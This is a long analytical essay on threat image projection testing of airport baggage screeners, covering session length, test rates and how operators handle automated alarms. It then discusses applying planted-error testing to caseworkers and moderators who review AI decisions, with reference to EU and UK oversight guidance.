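Nobody knows how long the benefit of a burst would last at a checkpoint. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, asked 803 people to look for skin cancers in blocks of 80 photographs of moles. A block with many cancers and full feedback made people more willing to report cancer throughout the next block. But a busy screener gets through 80 bags in little more than ten minutes. An airport could test how long the benefit lasts by giving a burst to randomly chosen screeners and comparing their TIP results over the following hours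 with everyone else's.

### The 20-minute limit

TIP records include the time of each result, so researchers can also use them to study how performance changes during a session. This matters to airports because European rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes at the monitor. An airport security expert told Buser that the limit probably came from vigilance research, in which people watching for simple signals often start to miss more of them after 15 to 20 minutes. Baggage screening differs from those tasks because the screener has to decide on every bag. Airports that have moved screening to a separate room would like longer sessions, since staff lose time walking to and from the checkpoint.

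Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed TIP records from one airport for sessions of up to 30 minutes. The hit rate held steady in sessions slower than the median pace of 5.4 images per minute, but in faster sessions it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so screeners were missing about twice as many test images by the end. The records did not include false alarms, so it is unclear whether screeners had become less able to spot threats or less willing to stop bags.

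The 2020 experiment with 71 screeners tested longer sessions. One group worked for 60 minutes without a break, and the other took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes. CASRA reports that the work involved Oslo Airport, which was introducing remote screening. Sensitivity did not fall in either group and rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because screeners needed time to warm up. Breaks had no measurable effect on hits or false alarms. Screeners without breaks reported more distress, and the breaks accounted for about 12% of the variation in distress. Sterchi (2023) describes this increase in distress as small in a later summary, *Should security officers be limited to 20 minutes of X-ray image screening?*

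This shows that professional screeners can concentrate for an hour under favourable conditions. Even in the session with fewer threats, one bag in eight contained a threat, several times the usual TIP rate. Participants also knew they were in an experiment and that a missed bomb would harm nobody.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) ran a four-month trial at an international airport, reported in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*. They randomly assigned screeners to sessions of up to 60 minutes or to the normal 20 minutes, and analysed data from 22 people in the first group and 19 in the second. All worked in a remote room, and together they inspected 436,512 images of passengers' bags.

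The published model of the long-session group can be used to estimate the hit rate for different times on task and workloads. "Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation before and after the average time on task, and low and high workload mean one standard deviation below and above the average number of images per minute.

| Workload | Hit rate early in the session | Hit rate late in the session |
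|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 87% | 88% |
| **Average** | 87% | 85% |
| **High** | 87% | 81% |

The decline at average workload was not statistically significant, but the difference between workloads was, which agrees with what Meuter and Lacherez found. Long sessions seem to do little harm at a moderate pace but noticeable harm at a fast one.

Screeners also worked faster and sent fewer bags for a search as a session went on. This is evidence against boredom as the main cause, since bored people should do worst when there are few bags. It doesn't fit simple exhaustion very well either, because tired people would normally slow down. Buser and colleagues prefer Rubinstein's (2020) theory that people save effort by speeding up and saying yes less often. In an earlier laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, hits and false alarms also fell and answers got faster over four hours of screening. Time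 on task therefore appears to act partly as low prevalence does, by making screeners quicker to let a bag through.

The two airport studies had different results at a fast pace. The long-session group averaged about 7 images per minute, above the 5.4 that Meuter and Lacherez used as the cutoff for a high pace, but its decline was not statistically significant. The quieter remote room may have helped, or the bags may have been simpler. Either way, an airport can't adopt 5.4 images per minute as a general safety threshold.

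Buser and colleagues suggest extending sessions to 30 or 40 minutes, first in remote rooms and then, if further trials go well, at checkpoints. Their screeners would probably agree, since the 15 who answered a survey said on average that screening became difficult after about 39 minutes and that about 32 minutes was ideal. The long-session group reported more engagement than the other group and no more distress.

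Screeners in the trial could stop whenever they felt tired, so the later minutes of long sessions come disproportionately from people who still felt fresh. The result may therefore not hold for fixed 40-minute sessions, which would keep tired screeners at the monitor as well. The two groups' average hit rates were almost identical, at 85.5% and 85.7%, but the trial had too few screeners to rule out a true difference of about 4 percentage points. The long sessions also lasted only 35 minutes on average, so the trial provides little evidence about a full hour.

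A flexible time limit would fit the evidence better than a longer one for everyone. Screeners in a quiet remote room could work for 30 minutes or more, with the right to stop early, and return to 20 minutes when the pace increases. Buser and colleagues point out that only 15% of images were screened under a high workload, so controlling the pace would barely change the airport's average hit rate. But security shouldn't be weaker at predictable times of day, so the average is the wrong measure.

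Differences between screeners explained about 5.5 times as much of the variation in hits as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. An airport with limited money would probably gain more from helping its weakest screeners than from adjusting its rota.

### Performance with the test running

These findings about session length all come from screeners who regularly saw threats. If test images help keep people alert, the decline over a session might start earlier or go further without them. TIP records cannot show whether this happens, because they stop when TIP is off.

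Every TIP score has the same limitation, because the test makes threats more common and so changes the behaviour it measures. A hit rate of 88% describes how screeners work while the test is running. This is not a problem if an airport runs TIP all the time and screeners treat real threats as they treat test images. But the score can mislead managers when TIP is off, as it was for an extended period on the TSA's new machines, or when they assume that it covers threats unlike any in the library. An airport can also improve its score by raising the test rate, but some of the improvement will probably disappear if the rate goes back down.

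An airport can measure this influence by randomly assigning sessions to different test rates, such as 1% and 4%. About 4,000 results at each rate would usually be enough to detect a difference of 2 percentage points, and the airport in the four-year study collected around 150,000 every half-year. If screeners did equally well at both rates, their scores would probably be a fair guide to how well they do when tests are even rarer. If they did worse at 1%, they would presumably do even worse with no tests.

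Only covert tests can measure performance with TIP switched off. To detect a difference of 5 percentage points in the pass rate, a researcher would need about 1,000 covert tests on lanes with TIP and another 1,000 on lanes without it. The airport in the four-year study would take about seven years to run that many. American airports together run about 6,500 covert tests a year, so a national regulator could have an answer within months if the screeners didn't recognise the testers.

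## Screeners who check a machine's alarms

At the checkpoints described so far, a screener looks at every bag and decides alone whether it is dangerous. With checked baggage, a machine often judges the bag first, and a person sees it only if the machine raises an alarm. In 1996 the FAA was preparing to use TIP on the operators of one such machine, so the idea of slipping test cases into the work of people who review automated decisions is about thirty years old.

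### A scanner that raised its own alarms

The machine was InVision's CTX 5000. Its successor was the scanner on which auditors found operators tampering with the settings in 1999. In 1994 the CTX 5000 became the first explosives detection system to earn FAA certification, according to the FAA's *Highly Successful Research* (1998). It used computed tomography, the technology behind hospital CAT scans, to take cross-sectional images of a suitcase. Its software measured the density of the objects inside and compared them with known explosives.

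If the software found nothing suspicious, the machine cleared the bag and nobody looked at it. Otherwise the operator decided whether to clear it, using images with the suspicious region outlined and figures for its density and mass.

*Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) explains that the machine needed an operator because it could detect explosives only by raising alarms on far more bags than staff could search by hand. The operator had to dismiss the false alarms without dismissing a correct one.

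### The FAA's plan for testing the operators

The FAA gave InVision a grant in 1995 to develop training and TIP for the machine. The agency's technical centre collected more than 300 bags containing realistic explosive devices for the images. Each test image was a CTI, a scan of a whole bag, and came with its alarm. The library also included harmless bags with false alarms, and a supervisor could set the mix.

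Cormier and Fobes wanted to know whether operators would keep performing well through a shift and over several weeks, whether the tests would slow down the baggage, and whether the results could show who could do the job. They planned a pilot with four operators in San Francisco, then a trial with 10 to 15 newly trained operators in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila.

Each operator in the main trial would first work without TIP for at least eight hours, then judge 30 stored alarms, half of them correct. Over the next two weeks, TIP would insert images of 60 bags with bombs and 12 harmless bags among those of passengers' luggage. The operator would then judge another 30 stored alarms, and TIP would continue at a lower rate for two months. The pilot also checked whether operators still recognised test images after three weeks.

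The plan separated the operator's performance from the machine's:

system hit rate = machine's hit rate × operator's hit rate on bags with alarms

system false alarm rate = machine's false alarm rate × operator's false alarm rate on bags with alarms

Suppose the machine raises an alarm on 90% of bombs and 20% of harmless bags, and the operator confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones. Together they detect 81% of bombs and stop 2% of harmless bags. The operator can only lower both rates, because the operator never sees a bag that the machine clears. TIP on this machine therefore tested how operators handled alarms, but could not test whether they would find a bomb the machine had missed.

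Some of the standards for success were low. For each class of alarm, operators as a group had to confirm a larger share of correct alarms than of false ones. They could meet this standard by confirming 40% of correct alarms and 20% of false ones, which would mean clearing 60% of the bombs the machine had found. TIP would count as effective if operators did about as well on the second set of 30 alarms as on the first. New operators usually improve in their first weeks, and this trial had no control group like the one planned for Los Angeles, so TIP could have met this standard without helping anyone. The plan also described a test of the machine and operator together, against a minimum hit rate and a maximum false alarm rate, but gave no figures for either.

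The researchers planned to compare how often operators rejected harmless test bags with how often they rejected passengers' bags that had set off false alarms. Five out of six test bags held a bomb, so operators who recognised a stored image as a test would probably call it suspect. They would then reject harmless test bags more often than passengers' bags. This part of the design was better than much of what came later, because it would detect even cues that operators could not describe. The later studies of realism could not rule out such cues.

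The final report was due in May 1997, but a search of public sources found no results. In 1999, the National Academies' *Bulk Explosives Detection* reported that the FAA had no plan to collect data on how operators resolved alarms at airports.

### Better than the machine at one thing, worse at another

Field tests of the same machine used simulated bombs but not TIP. The actual rates are classified, so the National Academies' *Baseline Characteristics of Explosives-Detection Systems Based on X-ray-Computed Tomography* gives them as percentages of the FAA's certification standards. The figures come from open tests at San Francisco with a sample of 131.

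| | Detection, as a share of the required rate | False alarms, as a share of the permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine alone** | 102% | 150% |
| **Machine and operator** | 89% | 5% |

Dividing the second row by the first gives the operators' own performance. They confirmed about 87% of correct alarms and only about 3% of false ones, so they were good at telling the two apart. Searching every bag with an alarm would have meant searching 30 times as many harmless bags. But the machine alone met the required detection rate, and the operators' checks brought the rate below that level. Operators also lowered the detection rate in blind tests at San Francisco and Atlanta. Most of the failed tests that Stefani described to Congress in 2000 followed the same pattern.

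The FAA certified only the machine. The National Research Council's *Human Factors* (1999) called this the most serious problem it found, and recommended that the FAA also require the machine and operator together to meet a set standard. It also recommended regular testing with simulated threats during normal work, and named TIP as a suitable technology. Some airports put so few bags through the machines that operators might have lost their skills from lack of practice.

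### Three tests in one

On the CTX 5000, every test image came with an alarm. Newer cabin-baggage systems can draw a red frame around a suspicious area, but the screener still inspects every bag. On these systems, a test image can measure three things, depending on whether it has a frame.

| Test image | Correct response | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat with an alarm on it** | Report the bag | Whether the screener accepts a correct alarm |
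| **Threat without an alarm** | Report the bag | Whether the screener finds what the machine missed |
| **Harmless bag with an alarm** | Clear the bag | Whether the screener can overrule a false alarm |

A single hit rate combines results for threats with and without a frame, and leaves out harmless images. Imagine two screeners at an airport where the software frames 80% of test threats. One reports only the bags with a frame. The other ignores the frames, searches every image and also finds 80% of the threats, so both have the same hit rate. If a new kind of bomb cut the software's hit rate to 50%, the first screener's would also fall to 50%, while the second might still find 80%. TIP results therefore need separate scores for threats with and without a frame.

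Separate scores take longer to collect. If 20% of test images were threats without a frame, a screener at the airport in the four-year study would see about 69 of them every half-year, and would take about 18 months to see the 214 needed for a reliability of 0.80. The airport could leave the frame off more test threats, but screeners would then think the machine misses more than it does, and might pay less attention to its alarms.

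Leaving every test threat unmarked would be worse. Since almost every threat screeners see is a test, they would learn from experience that the machine's alarms are always false.

It is easier to test how screeners handle false alarms, because passengers' bags set off plenty of them. Nearly all those bags are harmless, so the share that a screener reports is a good estimate of how often they fail to overrule a false alarm. The airport needs stored harmless bags mainly for the check that Cormier and Fobes devised.

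### How often screeners follow an alarm

Airports have two main ways of dealing with these alarms. In on-screen alarm resolution, the screener looks at the marked area and decides whether the bag needs a search. With an automated decision, every bag with an alarm is searched, whatever the screener thinks.

*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared both arrangements with unaided screening in experiments at two international airports. The automated decision gave the best detection, with slightly more false alarms. The machine helped screeners with less than a year's experience detect both kinds of explosive threat tested. Experienced screeners were already good at detecting one kind without help, and improved only on the other.

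In a later experiment, described in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), screeners inspected simulated cabin bags with one of three aids. One was typical of the machines then in use, one had fewer false alarms but missed more, and one was the typical machine switched on for only a quarter of bags.

| Aid | Machine's hit rate | Machine's false alarm rate | Alarms that were correct | Alarms that screeners followed |
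|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical** | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| **Fewer false alarms** | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| **On for a quarter of bags** | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The last two columns are very similar, as they would be if screeners followed alarms about as often as they expected them to be right. But a perfect screener, who confirmed every correct alarm and dismissed every false one, would produce the same match. We can learn little from the overall share of alarms that people follow unless we split it into correct and false alarms.

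With the typical aid, the screeners in this experiment ignored about half of the correct alarms on threats that they found hard to recognise. They still did better than chance, because they followed correct alarms more often than false ones. They also stopped a similar share of harmless bags with each aid, even though the typical aid raised four times as many false alarms as the others. An aid's weakness hardly mattered for threats that the screeners recognised well unaided. They still found most of these with the aid that marked only 21% of explosives.

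CASRA interprets the ignored alarms as a cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to alarms because so many have been false. This could be more serious at a real checkpoint. The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common threats are:

share of alarms that are correct = pH ÷ (pH + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of bags with explosives, H is the machine's hit rate and F is its false alarm rate. If 30% of the typical aid's alarms were correct, about 9% of the bags in the experiment contained explosives. At a checkpoint with TIP and covert tests, simulated explosives appear in 1% to 2% of images. With p at 1.5%, only about 6% of the typical machine's alarms would be correct, even if it marked test images as reliably as real bombs. Without tests, almost none would be correct. TIP could therefore help keep screeners responding to alarms, if it marks its test threats. Reducing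 the machine's false alarm rate to 5% would help more, raising the share of correct alarms from 6% to about 21%.

### Right and wrong alarms

*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) has the clearest figures on how screeners respond to right and wrong alarms. The analysis covered 98 screeners, some of whom worked without an aid. The others did either an easier or a harder version of the task with a simulated machine that had a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9%. The table shows how often these screeners reported a bag.

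| Image | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| **Bomb, with an alarm** | 58% | 46% |
| **Bomb, no alarm** | 40% | 18% |
| **Harmless bag, with an alarm** | 13% | 8% |
| **Harmless bag, no alarm** | 9% | 3% |

Combining the first two rows in the proportions the experiment used gives overall hit rates of about 54% and 39%. The machine alone would have detected 75%. It did help screeners on the easier task, who found more bombs than those working without an aid, but they missed much of the benefit it could have given them.

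On the harder task, screeners reported fewer bags of every kind, which suggests that they wanted more evidence before reporting anything. For bags with an alarm, the standard model's d′, a measure of how well screeners tell threats from harmless items, barely fell, from 1.33 on the easier task to 1.30 on the harder one. With the correction that Sterchi and colleagues recommend, and a slope of 0.6, it fell from 1.06 to 0.90. At least part of the drop in detection therefore seems to come from reluctance to report bags, which an airport can change with an instruction, rather than from poorer recognition, which takes training to fix.

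Huegli and colleagues recommend instructing screeners to send every bag with an alarm to a search. If screeners treated the other bags as they did in the experiment, and the search found every bomb, the overall hit rate would rise from 54% to 85% on the easier task and from 39% to about 80% on the harder one. The share of harmless bags that needed a search would rise from about 9% to 17% on the easier task and from about 3% to 12% on the harder one. That is a lot of extra searching, although machines with fewer false alarms would reduce it. CASRA cites simulations in which airports could search every bag with an alarm without extra staff if the machine's false alarm rate was about 5%.

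Huegli and colleagues attribute the missed unmarked bombs to screeners relying too much on the machine. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it seem, because each screener saw only four unmarked bombs, and those may have been hard to find with or without an aid. Overreliance is plausible, but testing it properly would mean showing the same bombs to some screeners with an alarm system and to others without one.

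The researchers also asked screeners how much they trusted the machine. Their answers had no statistically significant correlation with how often they followed alarms or how often they accepted that a bag without an alarm was harmless. An airport that wants to know how its staff use the machine therefore has to test them rather than ask how much they trust it.

### Alarms on the wrong object

The three kinds of test leave out what researchers call a miscue, in which a bag contains a threat but the machine marks something else. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied miscues in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, using 99 screeners and a machine that detected only explosives. For one group, all the wrong alarms were on harmless bags. For another, they were on harmless objects in bags that also contained a gun or a knife. A third group got equal numbers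 of each.

The groups with miscues missed the harder of the two kinds of weapon more often, by about 8 percentage points. The researchers suggest that screeners may stop searching after dealing with the alarm, which is also a risk after a TIP hit. They expect the effect to be larger at a real checkpoint, because threats are rarer there than in the experiment, where a quarter of the images contained one.

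The results for explosives were different. All three groups found at least 90% of them, although the machine marked only 75%, so screeners must have found at least 60% of the unmarked ones. In the 2022 experiment, screeners found at most 40% of the unmarked ones. Checking a machine's work seems to be a useful safeguard only when people can recognise the threat without help.

Miscues also affect TIP scores. An FTI may appear in a passenger's bag that already has a false alarm on another object. With a false alarm rate of 20%, about one test in five would become a miscue by accident. The system could record these tests separately and use them to measure the effect of miscues. If it does not, screeners on lanes where the machine raises more false alarms will face a harder test than their colleagues.

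### When the machine chooses what people see

CASRA describes automated detection of explosives as standard for hold baggage and increasingly common for cabin baggage, while software that recognises guns and knives by shape is becoming available. False alarm rates are also falling. In 2021 CASRA reported that some multi-view machines had rates below 10%, and that computed tomography scanners might soon get below 5%.

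TIP has run on computed tomography since the CTX 5000, which showed stored images of whole bags and so did not have to merge three-dimensional images. According to the 1998 patent, the method needs only minor changes for computed tomography. Cabin checkpoints with remote screening could also show stored images of whole bags, with an alarm stored alongside each image.

If airports search every bag that triggers an alarm, there is little point in testing whether screeners accept correct explosives alarms. The useful tests would then use threats that trigger no alarm, including any weapons the machine is not designed to detect. Huegli and colleagues advise that screeners still inspect every image for these.

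Some new systems remove that inspection. In *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, an article in the trade magazine a&s Adria, an industry representative describes checkpoints where operators see only the bags that the software has flagged. These operators, like those of the CTX 5000, cannot catch what the machine misses.

A TIP score can overstate how well such a system detects threats, because European rules forbid the software to clear a CTI, even if it would have cleared a real bag with the same contents. When a screener spots such a CTI, the score counts a threat that the checkpoint would have missed in a real bag. The airport could run the detection software on each stored bag beforehand and exclude from the score any threat the software fails to flag. To measure how many real threats the software lets through, someone would have to put physical test objects through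 the machine.

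## Applying the method to people who review AI decisions

Many people outside airports also check a machine's decisions. Caseworkers confirm benefit refusals made by software, and moderators review posts that software has flagged. Their employers can count how often these reviewers overrule the software, but normally can't tell how many of its mistakes they approve.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives an example from Spain. External auditors found that police officers followed the recommendations of Viogén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. This rate doesn't show how well the officers caught the system's mistakes. They caught all of them if Viogén was wrong only in the 5% of cases where they overruled it, but at most a quarter if it was wrong in 20% of cases.

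Some reviewers also have good reason to agree with the system. Poland's job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to decide how much help each unemployed person would get. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned this. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff passed many notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

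### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when they go wrong, override their output and stop them. The design must also help these people "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

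None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as benefit decisions, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

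Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, but does not require anyone to measure how well they do it. A caseworker may understand automation bias and still approve wrong refusals. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the act normally requires two people to verify each match separately. The second person will catch some mistakes the first misses, but this still doesn't show how many they both miss.

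In the UK, people have extra rights when a decision that significantly affects them is solely automated. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, discusses a hiring manager who "rubber-stamped" the rejection of candidates with low automated scores, and concludes that those decisions were solely automated. But a manager who had studied each application and agreed with the score would have rejected the same candidates. Testing managers with scores known to be wrong could help to tell the two apart.

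### Proposals to plant errors

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) examine how people become complacent when supervising a system that is usually right. They call this the control problem and report that it affects experts as much as novices. One remedy they consider is the catch trial, in which an organisation deliberately generates errors to keep reviewers alert. They find the idea promising but want more research before anyone issues guidelines.

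They reason that people watch an unreliable system more closely, and that catch trials make a good system seem less reliable than it is. But reviewers who underrate a system may also overrule it more often when it is right. Telling reviewers after each test that the error was planted, as TIP does, should reduce this risk.

The EDPS suggests giving reviewers short attention checks, including "simulated anomalies", and presents airport TIP as an example of how to keep people engaged. It also says that TIP's unpredictability prevents complacency, which is more than the airport evidence supports. In the laboratory, test trials mainly helped people find targets like those in the tests.

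The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI, lists as an option "mystery shopping exercises" that give reviewers deliberately misleading information. The wording is unclear, but the aim seems to be to test whether reviewers disagree with the AI when they should. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known-wrong cases in reviewers' training, and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed with the AI for rubber-stamping.

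Zerilli and colleagues, the EDPS and the ICO do not say how often to test reviewers, how many tests each person needs or how to score them. For now, anyone designing such tests has to extrapolate from airport screening, which is reliable only to the extent that the two jobs are similar.

### How many planted errors people catch

In a trial described in *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. About a quarter of the assessments contained a planted error. The experts caught 44% of these errors and disputed 10% of the correct assessments.

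Under the standard model, those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.13 and a response criterion (c) of about 0.72. The experts could distinguish right from wrong moderately well, but needed a lot of evidence before they disagreed with the AI. With a criterion of zero, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and disputed about 29% of the correct assessments. Instructions to challenge the AI more readily might therefore have helped them catch many more errors, but also led them to dispute many more correct assessments.

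The 44% may not apply to ordinary work. If errors were much rarer than one in four, reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of them. But reviewers might check more carefully when a mistake could cost someone their income.

The experts caught 51% of the planted false positives, in which the AI reported something that was not there, but only 40% of the false negatives, in which it missed something. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found a similar weakness in AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and the seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. These results may not apply to people, but software that refuses a benefit claim may well have overlooked a doctor's letter. A test containing only visible mistakes, and no omissions, could make caseworkers look better than they are.

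Other evidence suggests that people are easily misled. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in intelligence work that uses public sources. The only directly relevant evidence it cites is a study with a sample of ten, in which experts accepted deceptive threat reports as often as authentic ones.

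### Two jobs

Whether airport methods would work for reviewers depends on the job. A moderator might check 200 flagged posts a day and decide whether to remove each one. A seeded case for this job would be an acceptable post with a false flag. A caseworker might check 20 claims a day that software proposes to refuse, and a seeded case would be a valid claim marked for refusal.

Like the operators of the CTX 5000, neither of them sees what the software lets through. The test therefore can't cover harmful posts that the software fails to flag or invalid claims that it accepts.

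Both also need control cases, in which the software's decision is correct. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task, so needless overrides matter as well as missed errors. A caseworker who overturned 20% of 950 correct refusals would grant 190 invalid claims, however many wrong refusals they also caught.

Passengers' bags can serve as control cases at an airport because almost none of them contains a bomb. AI errors are much more common than bombs in bags, so a reviewer who overrules an AI system in an ordinary case may well be right. The ICO asks organisations to log overrides with the reasons for them, which is useful, but someone still has to establish which overrides were correct.

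### Knowing the right answer

A bag either contains a bomb or it doesn't. Many benefit decisions are nearly as clear, for example when the software has counted the same income twice. Others, such as how far an illness limits someone's ability to work, require judgement. Moderators have to make such judgements more often because, as the EDPS points out, people in different communities disagree about whether the same language is toxic.

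*Tampered ML* (2026) offers a way to check planted errors before using them. It tests whether AI models can find flaws planted in the design of machine-learning experiments. Human reviewers first saw the original and altered designs side by side and chose the sounder one. They then learned what the flaw was and judged it valid, ambiguous or invalid. An employer could have experienced staff check its planted errors in the same way and use only those they judge valid.

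This would remove most of the borderline cases, where the software may make many of its real mistakes. A moderator who restores nearly every obviously harmless post may do much worse with satire or news footage of a war. The score would therefore measure only how well reviewers catch clear mistakes. It would still be useful, because someone who approves many clear mistakes is probably doing little reviewing.

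Successful appeals are another source of answers for benefit agencies. The agencies would have to leave out appeals that succeeded because the applicant supplied new evidence, since the caseworker could not have known about it.

### Keeping tests away from real people

Most reviewers see their cases only on a screen, so an employer can test them with invented cases, as hold-baggage systems use images of whole bags. The employer should not test them by changing the software's recommendation on a real person's claim. If the caseworker missed the error and the correction failed, the test would deny someone money they were owed.

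The software can easily show an invented post to a single moderator without ever publishing it, so the moderator's decision affects no user.

An invented claim is harder to contain because a refusal normally triggers a letter and perhaps a change in payments, so the software has to intercept the decision first. A careful caseworker may also try to telephone the applicant or look up their tax record, which is impossible if the applicant is invented. Seeding therefore works best where caseworkers decide from the file alone. Elsewhere, the system could reveal the test as soon as the caseworker asks for more information, and count the request as a success if it concerned the planted error.

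The employer also has to keep test decisions out of its statistics and any data it uses to retrain the software. Otherwise the software could learn to repeat planted mistakes that reviewers approved.

### How long it takes to score one person

Airports can score individual screeners because each one makes so many similar decisions. At the airport in the four-year study, a reliability of 0.80 required an average of 214 test images per screener. If reviewers also needed 214 test cases each, and 2% of their cases were seeded, the time needed to score each reviewer would be as follows.

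| | Moderator (200 cases a day) | Caseworker (20 cases a day) |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeded cases per day** | 4 | 0.4 |
| **Working days to reach 214** | 54 | 535 |
| **Working days if control cases take up half of the 2%** | 107 | 1,070 |

The moderator's employer would have a usable score in about 11 weeks, but the caseworker's employer would have to wait more than two years. By then the rules, the software and the caseworker's skill might all have changed.

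But 214 comes from one airport, and the right number for reviewers could be very different, depending mostly on how much their catch rates vary. Suppose reviewers catch 44% of errors on average, like the experts who checked the teaching assessments. If their true catch rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 40 seeded cases each would give a reliability of 0.80. With a standard deviation of 5 points, each reviewer would need about 390. An employer therefore needs a pilot study to estimate this variation before deciding how long to collect results.

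Even where individual scores are impractical, an employer can measure a team. A group of 25 caseworkers would complete 214 seeded cases in about 22 working days, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about 7 percentage points. Seeding more cases would produce individual scores sooner, but even if 10% of cases were seeded, the caseworker would need 107 days and would spend a tenth of that time on invented claims.

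Seeded cases also make errors more common. If the software wrongly refuses 1% of claims, a seeding rate of 2% roughly triples the number of errors a caseworker sees, so the caseworker may score better on the tests than they would perform without them. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, the same seeding rate makes much less difference.

### Errors that look real

Seeded errors should resemble those the software makes. Litvak notes that it is unknown how the errors planted in the psychology papers compare with those in real papers. An employer can instead use real errors, which it can collect by running its software on old cases with known answers. If the software is wrong on 2% of them, the employer would need about 10,700 old cases to find 214 errors.

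This method also keeps the explanation and confidence score that the software gives with each mistake. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. If seeded errors came without the usual explanation, reviewers might catch them more easily than real ones, or learn to recognise them as tests.

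Old cases go out of date, though. A benefit claim shows last year's dates and income limits, and a post may refer to events that people have forgotten. Someone can update these details, but then has to check that the AI's decision is still wrong. The employer also has to collect new mistakes when the developer changes the software, because the new version may make different ones.

A moderator would see about 900 seeded cases a year and a caseworker about 90. Moderators therefore need a much larger library, but a post is quicker to prepare than a complete benefit file. Employers should also give colleagues different cases at different times, since people who share an office will talk about the tests.

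### An independent check on the scores

An employer also needs to know whether reviewers who catch seeded errors catch real ones. Airports use covert tests to check this. For AI reviewers, the closest equivalent is to have experienced staff decide a random sample of ordinary cases again. These staff should reach their own conclusion before seeing what the software and the first reviewer decided, because they may otherwise be biased towards the same answer.

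The audit needs a large sample. Suppose an employer splits its reviewers into halves by their scores on seeded cases, and 1.5% of the decisions approved by the better half are wrong, compared with 3.5% for the weaker half. The auditors would need to check about 950 approvals from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Checking all 1,900 would take about 32 hours for content moderators, at one minute per post, but about 1,900 hours for caseworkers, at one hour per claim, which is more than a year's work for one person.

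A platform can audit thousands of moderation decisions quickly, but its auditors will often disagree about the right answer. A benefit agency's auditors will agree more often, but they will take much longer to check each decision. The agency could use successful appeals as a faster check, but it would miss everyone who was wrongly refused and did not appeal.

A random audit can also replace seeding where a reviewer handles few cases or real errors are common. However, as the EDPS says of sampling in general, an audit comes after the decision, when a wrong refusal may already have done harm.

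### Objections to seeding

Seeding deceives staff, since a reviewer who opens a seeded case believes it concerns a real person. Employers can limit the deception by telling reviewers in advance that tests will happen and what the results are for, and by identifying each test as soon as it is over. This openness may also make the tests more useful. Zerilli and colleagues cite an experiment in which people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy, although they also cite a warning that the result is not conclusive.

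Tests also take time. At a rate of 2%, they would take up about ten minutes of an eight-hour day in either job, or about twenty with an equal number of control cases. This is a small burden if the employer reduces the ordinary workload to match. Otherwise, reviewers will hurry and give real applicants less attention.

The objection about stress is more serious for moderators, many of whom already look at violent material without adequate psychological support. Their seeded cases need not add to the stress, because a wrongly flagged post is harmless by definition. A platform could use spam and other rule-breaking posts that are not distressing as the control cases. Moderators and caseworkers may still feel that their employer is trying to catch them out, especially if a low score can lower their pay. An employer could reduce this fear by publishing only team results at first, and later responding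 to a low individual score with training and a second test.

A low score may also reflect the job more than the person. Reviewers who have only seconds for each case, or whose manager discourages overrides, will miss errors whatever their skill. The EDPS warns against making the operator a scapegoat for such failures. To help find the cause, an employer could give randomly chosen reviewers a smaller caseload for a month and see whether they catch more seeded errors than their colleagues. A manager with throughput targets should not control the tests, because that manager would have the same reason to make them easy as the companies that ran TIP in 1999.

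Seeding could also harm real applicants, even if every invented case stays inside the system. In a footnote, Zerilli and colleagues worry that caseworkers might come to think "odd" looking cases were "probably not real". People with complicated lives have odd-looking files, and the software may get their cases wrong most often. A caseworker who mistook such a person's claim for a test might give it less thought. Seeded cases should therefore look ordinary as often as real errors do, and some control cases should look odd. Scoring the tests also helps, because it gives a caseworker who suspects a test a reason to decide the case correctly.

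Finally, good test results could become an excuse for keeping bad software. Suppose a system proposes 100,000 benefit refusals a year and 10% of them are wrong. Caseworkers who caught 80% of the errors would score well, but 2,000 people a year would still be wrongly refused benefits. The employer should first try to reduce the software's errors or limit what it can decide.

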